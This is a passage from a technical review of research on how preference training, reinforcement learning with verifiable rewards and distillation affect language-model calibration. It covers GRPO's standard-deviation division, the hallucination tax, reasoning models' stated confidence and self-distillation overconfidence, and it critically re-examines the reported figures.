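| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 82% | 0.584 |

In Leng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary PPO usually improved the calibration of Llama3-8B, although they summarize it as harmful. The model's ECE fell in 9 of 12 cases across six datasets and two ways of prompting. On CommonsenseQA, mean confidence rose by about one point and accuracy by almost five, which reduced the gap between them. For Mistral-7B, ordinary PPO raised the ECE of direct answers on five of the six datasets, but by less than 0.02 each time.

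The control is better evidence than ordinary PPO that a reward model's preference for high confidence ratings causes overconfidence. Ordinary PPO prompts don't ask for a rating, so that preference has little effect. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, Llama3-8B learned to state nearly 100% confidence for everything on this test, and its AUROC fell almost to chance. Using the corrected reward model on the same prompts lowered its mean confidence to 89%.

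The corrections lowered confidence more than they improved discrimination. PPO-C's AUROC on CommonsenseQA was no better than that of ordinary PPO or instruction tuning alone, so rescaling the stated confidence scores might have had much the same effect. The corrections did little harm to conversation quality. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, Llama3-8B got 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

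### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues propose that preference collapse makes models overconfident on multiple-choice tests. In preference collapse, training turns a mild preference for one response into near-certainty, as in the earlier DPO example. They argue that this tendency carries over to exam questions, so the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong. A reward model's bias toward high confidence ratings cannot directly explain this overconfidence, because the model states no confidence on these tests.

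Their remedy is to fine-tune the preference-trained model to give the correct letter on exam questions. They trained on 3,000 questions from MMLU, the medical exam set MedMCQA and the science set OpenBookQA, and tested on 2,000 others from the same sources. For comparison, they also applied temperature scaling, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

| Model | Preference training | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy, fine-tuning |
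|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | RLHF | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | DPO | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

Fine-tuning cut ECE from 14–20% to 2–7% and slightly raised every model's accuracy. The models also kept what they had learned from preference training. In pairs of responses from a preference dataset, each model gave the preferred response the higher probability at least as often as before. Xiao and colleagues take these results as evidence that preference-trained models can usually become calibrated without losing accuracy.

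Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling is less clear than it appears in the table. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in the fine-tuning, fine-tuning gave a much lower ECE for Olmo 2 and Mistral-7B, but temperature scaling was slightly better for Tülu 3 and Vicuna. The ranking also depends on the measure. On questions from the training sources, temperature scaling did better for all four models on class-wise ECE, which covers the probability of every option instead of only the chosen one.

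The successful repair does not show what damaged the models' calibration, because training on correct answer letters with log loss should improve calibration on similar questions whatever the cause. Xie and colleagues obtained a comparable repair in a model whose last stage of training was reinforcement learning. A more direct test would be to train copies of a model with DPO at several penalty strengths, then check whether the copies with the most collapsed preferences were also the most overconfident on exams. Xiao and colleagues also chose models that were notably badly calibrated, so their sample was not representative.

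### How far one temperature can go

Three years earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had reported a much simpler repair in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They mainly studied base models of up to 52 billion parameters, but they also ran a quick experiment on models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three separate evaluations. On a two-option question, this lowers a confidence of 95% to 76%.

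The shared temperature suggests that RLHF made the models more confident in much the same way on different kinds of questions, while largely preserving which answers they were more sure of. But the evidence is calibration curves, without AUROC figures, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't undo.

Whether a temperature can restore the original probabilities depends on how training changed the logits. If training multiplied every gap between options by 2.5, a temperature of 2.5 restores them exactly. In the DPO example, training instead adds about 4.1 to the gap, whatever its original size. Suppose a model starts with 60% on its favored answer to one question and 90% on another, each with one alternative, and annotators prefer the favored answer 60% of the time in both cases. At a β of 0.1, DPO's optimal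 probabilities are about 98.9% and 99.8%. A temperature of 11 brings the first back to 60%, but it lowers the second to 64% rather than 90%. The model is still more confident on the second question, so discrimination is preserved, but no single temperature can recover both probabilities.

Real DPO training may not reach that optimum, and Xiao and colleagues' results are less extreme. Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of their models' ECE on questions from the same sources. This agrees with the 2022 finding that temperature scaling helps, but "largely fixed" would overstate the improvement. The benefit carried over unevenly to new questions. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling lowered Olmo 2's ECE only from 0.133 to 0.116.

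The two proposed causes are therefore compatible. Leng and colleagues studied verbalized confidence, which a reward model can influence only if its inputs include such statements, while Xiao and colleagues studied token-probability confidence. The same training run could collapse the probabilities behind a model's answers and leave its stated confidence almost unchanged, or do the reverse.

Studies disagree about whether preference training worsens calibration further after instruction tuning. Zhu and colleagues applied PPO to their Alpaca-tuned LLaMA-7B and found no significant further rise in ECE over three epochs, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that DPO clearly worsened calibration in Mistral-7B.

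Differences in training and measurement could explain this. Zhu's group used LoRA for the PPO stage, which had limited the damage from instruction tuning in their own experiments. They also started from the model that training on Alpaca had already made overconfident, whereas the Mistral model was still fairly well calibrated when DPO began. One group measured confidence by the probability of a single token, and the other by sampling. The results are compatible with light preference training doing little harm and heavier training doing more, but neither group tested this by varying the strength of training.

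## Controlled experiments on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Changing one term in a reinforcement learning algorithm can make a model's calibration much worse without affecting its accuracy. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this with GRPO, which scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt. Standard GRPO divides these scores by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In one experiment, the expected calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it, while accuracy was 75% in both cases.

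### GRPO with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict partly random events and rewarded each prediction with its log score. A model that gives an event an 80% probability receives ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. The log score is a proper scoring rule, so this reward favors calibrated predictions. If a model trained with this reward becomes badly miscalibrated, the training algorithm is the likely cause.

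One experiment used 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own known rate of "yes" answers. In place of a language model, it used a set of adjustable weights that picked one of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, for each category.

The other experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and real biological data. Biologists had lowered the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how each change affected other genes in the cell. Qwen3-4B had to state the probability that lowering a given gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The test covered only genes whose effects were not in the training data.

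Bereket and Leskovec also tried PPO and RLOO, neither of which divides by the standard deviation. RLOO is a simpler algorithm that compares each sample with the average of the others. In the table's accuracy figures, a probability above 50% counts as a "yes".

| Algorithm | Artificial data: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Gene data: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 0.239 | 0.75 | 67% | 0.292 | 0.69 |
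| GRPO without division | 75% | 0.002 | 0.82 | 68% | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 75% | 0.002 | 0.82 | 68% | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 75% | 0.005 | 0.82 | 67% | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial data, the model trained with standard GRPO learned to predict 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. Its yes-or-no choices were still the best possible, so accuracy did not fall. But it was 99% confident in predictions that were right 75% of the time, which accounts for the ECE of 0.24.

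The gene experiment may exaggerate the damage somewhat. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated all four models after the same number of training steps, which was the best stopping point for the other three. Standard GRPO's score on validation data had begun to fall much earlier, so stopping its training sooner might have given a better-calibrated model.

Rescaling the predictions could correct only part of the problem, because their ranking also got worse. The AUROC in the table, which measures how well the predictions rank events that happened above events that didn't, fell on both datasets. The loss is larger when AUROC instead measures how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. On the artificial data, standard GRPO is equally confident in every prediction, so this second AUROC is 0.5. A model that knew the true rates would reach about 0.72 if those rates were spread evenly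 between 0 and 1.

With the same even spread, standard GRPO's Brier score is about 0.245. Replacing its 99% predictions with 75%, and its 1% predictions with 25%, improves the score to 0.188. Predicting the true rates gives 0.167. Rescaling closes about three-quarters of the gap between 0.245 and 0.167, but it can't close the rest because the model no longer distinguishes a category with a rate of 55% from one with a rate of 95%.

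### Why the division favors extreme predictions

GRPO converts the reward r(i) of each response in a group into an advantage:

advantage(i) = (r(i) − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and half of the group predicts 60% while the other half predicts 80%. The outcome is the same for the whole group. The last column weights the two outcomes by their probabilities.

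| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for predicting 60% | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.632 |
| Reward for predicting 80% | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.639 |
| Advantage of 80%, without division | +0.144 | −0.347 | −0.003 |
| Advantage of 80%, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, 60% and 80% score almost the same, as they should when the true probability is 70%. The log score discourages overconfidence because the higher prediction gains a little when the event happens but loses more than twice as much when it doesn't.

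GRPO divides by 0.144 when the event happens, because the rewards are close together, and by 0.347 when it doesn't, because they are further apart. This makes the gain and the loss both equal to 1, so the higher prediction scores better on average because the event happens more often than not.

The same thing happens at higher probabilities. If half of the group predicts 80% and half predicts 95%, the advantage of 95% is −0.148 without the division and +0.4 with it. Training with the division therefore keeps raising the prediction until it reaches the highest value available.

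Real groups contain more than two different predictions, so the effect is usually less stark. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive a general formula for large groups. If outcome k has true probability q(k), and the rewards have standard deviation σ(k) when k occurs, then GRPO's next update aims at probabilities proportional to

q(k) / σ(k).

With predictions of 60% and 80%, this gives a target of 85% instead of 70%. As the model trains toward the target, the target keeps moving away from the true probability. For example, once the predictions have risen to 80% and 95%, the target is 95%.

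The bias is absent at first if the model spreads its predictions evenly between 0 and 1, because the two standard deviations are then equal. It appears when the predictions gather on one side of 50%, and then it grows. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for a reward based on the Brier score, though they did not train a model with that reward. They also ruled out clipping, which limits the size of each update, as a cause, because changing the clipping limit made almost no difference on the artificial data.

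Ye and colleagues confirmed the effect on a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. They trained it to search for news and forecast real events, and tested both Brier and log rewards. The division made the model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often its top choice was right. Their formula also shows that with several possible outcomes, the division can cause overconfidence, flatten the probabilities, or shift them from one outcome to another.

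Some forecasting researchers had already dropped the division. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) removed it because it shrinks the large penalties for rare, confident mistakes, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) leaves it out for a similar reason. But according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), methods that reward a model for stating accurate confidence in its own answers still usually include it. In those methods, a group can contain both right and wrong answers, so the calculation above does not apply directly.

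### Training on right-or-wrong rewards

The division matters less when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with this reward, an idealized version of GRPO maximizes a rescaled version of the probability of a right answer. The rescaling does not change which policy is best. Overconfidence can still arise because the reward is linear in the answer probabilities, as explained earlier.

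In an ordinary run of this kind, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for about 120 steps on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. During training they tested it on AIME24, a set of hard problems from a 2024 American competition. The model's mean token-probability confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, leaving it almost equally confident in everything it wrote.

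To track overconfidence, they used positive calibration error (PCE), which is ECE restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

PCE = Σ (n(b) / N) × (conf(b) − acc(b)), summed over bins with conf(b) > acc(b).

Suppose half of a model's answers have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 50% confidence and 60% accuracy. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. Its PCE, which includes only the overconfident half, is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

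The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Qwen3-8B | Confidence signal | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | Token probability | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| After GRPO | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Before GRPO | Verbalized | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| After GRPO | Verbalized | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

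Measured by PCE, the model's token probabilities became more overconfident as its accuracy rose. On AIME24 alone, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5% and PCE from 0.431 to 0.505. But after training, PCE is much larger than ECE (0.362 against 0.248), which is impossible if both use the same answers and bins, because PCE is one part of the sum that makes up ECE.

Other measures suggest that overconfidence fell. ECE improved for both signals, and so did PCE for verbalized confidence. On AIME24, mean confidence rose by about 10 points while accuracy rose by 15, which would reduce the overconfidence gap from about 60 points to 56. Ma and colleagues introduced PCE because ECE can fall just because accuracy improves, but PCE has the same weakness, since the two measures are equal when a model is overconfident in every bin.

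The decline in AUROC is better evidence of harm, because higher accuracy does not automatically change it. AUROC fell for both signals, and verbalized confidence ended up barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On three programming benchmarks in the same study, however, GRPO raised AUROC each time, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. And when Ma and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, and ECE fell in nine.

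Ma and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict correctness from token probabilities after GRPO. Its average AUROC was 0.575, well below the 0.749 of the unprocessed token probabilities, so the classifier was probably the problem. They conclude instead that RLVR distorts the model's internal representations too much for later repairs to work, but their results don't support this. They did not try temperature scaling.

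This kind of training can reduce a model's discrimination even without the division. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on right-or-wrong rewards, with neither the division nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Accuracy rose steadily while AUROC fell. On AIME 2025, AUROC after training was 0.63 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.54 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

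They calculated AUROC by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, using the average log probability of each response's tokens. This is a harder test than usual, since a model can't raise its score by being less confident on difficult questions. They explain that GRPO's updates increase the average difference in log probability between right and wrong answers, but that this average can grow because well-ranked pairs move further apart while badly ranked pairs stay as they are. The ranking therefore need not improve, though this doesn't prove that it must get worse.

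Comparisons with other kinds of training have had mixed results. Xie and colleagues trained a third copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, on the same material as the SFT and DPO copies described earlier. Its confidence became less reliable, while the SFT copy's became more reliable. But *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that on mathematics problems, reinforcement learning gives the most useful confidence for choosing among several sampled solutions. A method that accounts for where in the response the confidence comes from beat simple majority voting by 6.1 points. After reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only once the model had committed to an approach, so an average over the whole response, as in the AIME test above, could miss some of that information.

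### The hallucination tax

RLVR can also make a model less likely to say that it cannot answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 problems from DeepScaleR. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A right answer earned 1 point. A wrong answer earned nothing, and neither did a refusal, because all the training problems were supposed to have answers.

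They then tested the models on unanswerable questions: 600 mathematical word problems from the UMWP dataset, 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, and 246 altered competition problems. In one altered problem, someone erases one number from a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the model has to find the erased number. In the original problem, the set starts at 1, but the altered version leaves this out, so several answers are possible. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

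All four models refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP fell from 30% to 8%. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rate after training was 9% or lower, and in the other it was 16%. However, the models were not good at refusing before training either, with average rates across the three datasets of between 0 and about 20%.

Shi and colleagues used PPO, so GRPO's division cannot be the cause. The right-or-wrong reward, which favors guessing, is a more likely explanation. The test does not measure calibration directly, because the models did not state their confidence. It also accepted only the exact words "I don't know" in the final answer, so a model that said in other words that information was missing would have failed.

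Shi and colleagues largely reversed the effect by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding refusals on them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the questions in UMWP and 99% of those in SelfAware, although it had trained only on mathematics. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on problems from a 2023 competition. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly changed with the same proportion of unanswerable problems, and refused only 4% of the questions in UMWP.

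The 99% figure for factual questions needs some caution because all the answerable questions in the test were mathematical. The study therefore does not show whether the model also began to refuse factual questions it could have answered.

### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and many of them learned to do so through RLVR. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that these models stated better-calibrated confidence than instruction-tuned models did. This suggests that such training does not always damage calibration. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with instruction-tuned models from the same families, on six sets of questions. Each model reasoned about the question, then placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from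 "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier scores and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The table shows two of the pairs on factual questions, where reasoning has little effect on accuracy.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 (instruction-tuned) | TriviaQA | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | TriviaQA | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 |
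| GLM-4 (instruction-tuned) | NonambigQA | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | NonambigQA | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | TriviaQA | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | TriviaQA | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |

GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA but still better calibrated, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the improvement in calibration. However, the published tables give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so one set is probably a copying error. Counting the two as one model leaves 27 better results out of 30.

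Several experiments suggest that the gain in calibration comes from the reasoning a model does while answering. Yoon and colleagues cut off the models' reasoning at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they reasoned longer, while the other models' calibration stayed about the same or got worse.

They also edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen, which had an ECE of 0.042 on TriviaQA with its full reasoning. When they removed the passages where it explored alternatives or went back on a step, ECE rose to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. Removing the part where it considered its own confidence raised ECE only to 0.063. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised ECE to 0.109 but improved AUROC to 0.837. The model became more confident overall and mostly chose either 95% or 65%, but it usually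 chose 95% for correct answers and 65% for wrong ones.

The best evidence comes from prompting models without training them further. Yoon and colleagues gave ordinary instruction-tuned models three examples of a reasoning model's slow, exploratory thinking. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Two other models also improved. Since the models' weights hadn't changed, the style of reasoning must have made the difference.

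These results are compatible with RLVR harming calibration. Yoon and colleagues did not test one model before and after RLVR, and some of their reasoning models learned to reason by other means, such as R1-Distill-Qwen, which imitated the written reasoning of a larger model. Without its reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.150 on TriviaQA, slightly worse than Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.129. Ma and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B before and after GRPO in its non-thinking mode and found that its stated confidence became less informative. RLVR may therefore directly make a model's confidence less reliable while also teaching it to reason in a way that improves the confidence it states.

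The results also seem to conflict with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that chain of thought can break calibration, but the two studies measured different kinds of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues measured sampling confidence and compared the same models with and without a chain of thought. Yoon and colleagues measured verbalized confidence, and in their main comparison both kinds of model wrote out their reasoning. A model states its confidence after reasoning, so it can take into account whether the reasoning went well. Sampling confidence involves no such review, so the same chain of thought could improve the calibration of one and worsen that of the other. The problem with sampling confidence also appeared mainly in mathematics, while Yoon and colleagues ran their detailed experiments on factual questions.

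More reasoning does not always improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they made reasoning models continue by adding the word "Wait" to the end of their reasoning. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looks at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude between the lowest and highest levels. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals mean confidence, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers. This doesn't show that their calibration got worse overall, because higher confidence would improve calibration on questions they got right.

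Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models classified 48.7% of the statements correctly, and models that could search for evidence classified 89.3% correctly. For questions like these, a model may gain more from looking up evidence than from reasoning longer.

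## Controlled experiments on distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's probability for every token, whereas reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward gives a model only one number per answer. The student can therefore copy the teacher's confidence along with its answers. Its calibration depends on how well calibrated the teacher is, and on whether the student will have the information the teacher's confidence was based on.

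### What a student inherits from its teacher

In ordinary distillation, the student trains on a fixed set of examples. A classifier's loss usually combines two log losses, one against the correct label and the other against the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives an option 70%, the second loss is lowest when the student also gives it 70%, even if the teacher is right much less often.

An overconfident teacher can produce an overconfident student. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a teacher language model with a mean confidence of 74.5% on multiple-choice questions but an accuracy of only 44.7%. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. A second student was trained on the outputs of a probe, a small classifier that reads the teacher's internal activations. The probe was well calibrated, with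 52% confidence and 50.3% accuracy. The student trained on it was overconfident by 6 points, compared with 21 for the first student.

Good calibration can also transfer from teacher to student. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025), small text classifiers trained by teachers designed to express uncertainty came close to them in both accuracy and calibration, and sometimes did better. This transfer is not guaranteed, and Huang (2026) illustrates the problem in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* with reliability diagrams for a large teacher and its small student. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* suggests that one reason is that the student will face situations the teacher could handle but the student cannot, so confidence that suited the teacher is too high for the student.

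A teacher's calibration may also affect how accurate its student becomes. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) trained two small image classifiers with each of 17 teachers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It measured adaptive calibration error, which resembles ECE but covers the probabilities of all the classes and puts the same number of images in each bin. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% of the variation in accuracy for one student and 90% for the other, compared with 68% and 56% for the teacher's own accuracy.

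Their explanation is that an overconfident teacher gives the student little information beyond the correct label. Suppose the teacher's probabilities are a mixture of the correct label, with weight k, and calibrated probabilities, with weight 1 − k. If the distillation loss has weight λ, the student's total loss puts a weight of 1 − λ + λk on the label and λ(1 − k) on the calibrated probabilities. With λ = 0.9 and k = 0.5, the weight on the label is 0.55, compared with 0.1 for a calibrated teacher (k = 0). The student then learns much less about which wrong classes resemble the right one.

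Kim and colleagues also softened the teachers' probabilities by temperature scaling, which left the teachers' accuracy unchanged. With ordinary distillation, student accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.0 points in six teacher-student pairs with similar architectures. This is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation is, but softer probabilities might help a student even if they were no better calibrated. The main results also concern the student's accuracy rather than its calibration, and image classifiers rather than language models.

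### On-policy distillation with a helped teacher

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers, so it covers the student's mistakes, which a fixed set of good examples would not contain. A common loss is the reverse KL divergence, which for each position is

Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / t(v)), summed over all tokens v,

where p(v) is the student's probability for the token and t(v) is the teacher's.

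If the answer ends with a stated confidence, this loss also applies to the confidence. Suppose the student is equally likely to write 0.4 or 1.0, while the teacher would write 1.0 with 95% probability and 0.4 with 5%. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95) = 0.83 nats. It reaches zero only when the student also writes 1.0 with 95% probability and 0.4 with 5%.

The teacher can be a larger model, or the same model with help in its prompt, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. The second method, self-distillation, lets developers train a model without a stronger one, but the student won't have that help when people use it. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-distillation makes models overconfident because the teacher's certainty rests on evidence the student lacks.

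For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts, but in 95% when it can see a solution. With the solution, a confidence of 95% is well calibrated. If the student learns to state 95% but is still right only 40% of the time without the solution, it is overconfident by 55 points. Its expected Brier score is 0.54, compared with 0.24 if it stated 40%.

Zhang and colleagues make their argument in three propositions. The first is that a helped model's chance of success depends on both the question and the help. If help does not change the average success rate, the best estimate of that chance from the question alone, measured by squared error, is the unhelped model's success rate. For example, if half the hints raised the success rate from 40% to 75% and the other half were misleading and lowered it to 5%, the average would still be 40%. A student that learned the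 average of its teacher's confidence would then be calibrated, even though it never saw the hints.

Overconfidence comes from the choice of help, the subject of the third proposition. Developers pick solutions that work, so the helped model succeeds more often on average than the student, which makes its success rate too high a target for the student's confidence. The second proposition concerns the answers themselves. Informative help lowers the entropy of the teacher's responses, and a student that matches them becomes more certain of what to write. For example, if the probabilities of two candidate answers change from 40% and 60% to 95% and 5%, the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20 nats.

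The propositions compare the teacher's success rate with the student's, but the student also improves during training. If the student reached 95% accuracy, 95% confidence would be justified. The propositions also don't address the confidence the teacher states, which may differ from how often it is right.

### Testing the claim against the results

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with two self-distillation methods. In SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), the teacher receives a correct example response from the dataset. In SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), it receives one of the model's own successful attempts. They tested the models on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on a tool-use task that required choosing the right software function and inputs for a user's request. All the models gave a confidence between 0 and 1 after answering.

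| Model and test | Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 | 58.7 points |
| | SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 | 48.1 |
| | SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 0.157 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | None | 64.7% | 97.1% | 0.324 | 32.4 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 99.6% | 0.321 | 32.0 |
| | SDPO | 66.2% | 97.3% | 0.298 | 31.1 |
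| Olmo-3-7B, science | None | 33.8% | 83.1% | 0.492 | 49.3 |
| | SDFT | 45.2% | 88.2% | 0.429 | 43.0 |
| | SDPO | 63.0% | 94.9% | 0.286 | 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | None | 54.4% | 91.1% | 0.367 | 36.7 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 98.1% | 0.304 | 30.5 |
| | SDPO | 68.0% | 98.5% | 0.314 | 30.5 |

"None" means no self-distillation. A few figures are slightly inconsistent, since ECE can't be smaller than the size of the gap.

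In Zhang and colleagues' table, self-distillation reduced overconfidence in all eight cases, although they write that it systematically worsens overconfidence and widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. Mean confidence rose in every case, but accuracy rose more, so both the gap and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell. The Brier score also improved in every case. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, SDFT raised confidence by 7.5 points and accuracy by 18.1, which narrowed the gap by 10.6.

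The starting models left little room for the gap between confidence and accuracy to widen. Qwen3-8B was already 89.7% confident on science questions, so its confidence could rise by at most 10.3 points, and any larger gain in accuracy had to narrow the gap. Some of the changes are also too small to interpret. The tool-use accuracies for the starting models and SDFT are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests that the test had only 68 questions. Qwen3-8B's ECE on that test fell from 0.324 to 0.321, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

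The claim holds up better on tasks outside the training data. When SDFT models were trained on one task and tested on the other, ECE was higher than before training in all four cases. In three, it rose by between 0.005 and 0.014. In the fourth, where Olmo was trained on tool use and tested on science questions, ECE rose from 0.492 to 0.574. Accuracy fell by about one point while mean confidence rose by seven.

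After SDFT on science questions and then on tool use, Qwen3-8B had the same accuracy on tool use as before any training, 64.7%, but its mean confidence had risen from 97.1% to 99.9% and its ECE from 0.324 to 0.352. However, in two of the four cases of training on two tasks in succession, ECE ended lower than before any training.

SDFT also reduced discrimination on the training task in two of four cases. Zhang and colleagues measured discrimination by strict pairwise ranking (SPR), the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. SPR gives no credit for ties, whereas AUROC gives half, so a model that is always 100% confident has an SPR of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. The larger drop was for Qwen3-8B on tool use, where SPR fell from 0.396 to 0.085. An SPR of 0.085 means an AUROC of at most 0.54, even if every other pair was a tie. SDPO raised SPR in all four cases.

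It is less clear that the teacher's extra information caused the rise in confidence. In SDFT, the example response in the teacher's prompt ended with a stated confidence of 1.0, so the teacher may have copied that number. Removing the number from the prompt would test this. The same study trained both models with GRPO, which has no teacher, and ECE was higher than with SDPO in three of the four comparisons. Overconfidence of about this size can therefore arise without a teacher that has extra information.

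Zhang and colleagues also describe a "scaling law of miscalibration", in which more capable models remain overconfident. They tested 12 commercial and open models from other developers on the science questions, and most were overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 99.7% confident and 71.9% accurate. But for Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model, accuracy and mean confidence were both 83.8%, with an ECE of 0.027. GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. These results don't follow a law, and they can't show what on-policy distillation did, because the developers of many of these models haven't disclosed how they trained them.

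The results support the narrower claim that self-distillation from a helped teacher raises a model's stated confidence and can leave it badly overconfident, but widens the gap between confidence and accuracy only when accuracy doesn't rise as much as confidence.

### When the student stops expressing doubt

Accuracy sometimes falls instead. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 math problems that it could solve only some of the time. They counted ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". Without seeing a solution, the model averaged 182.5 of these words per response and got 30% of the problems right. When it could see a full solution, it averaged 8.8 and got 98% right. Much of the drop came from shorter responses, but the model also used these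 words less often, falling from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

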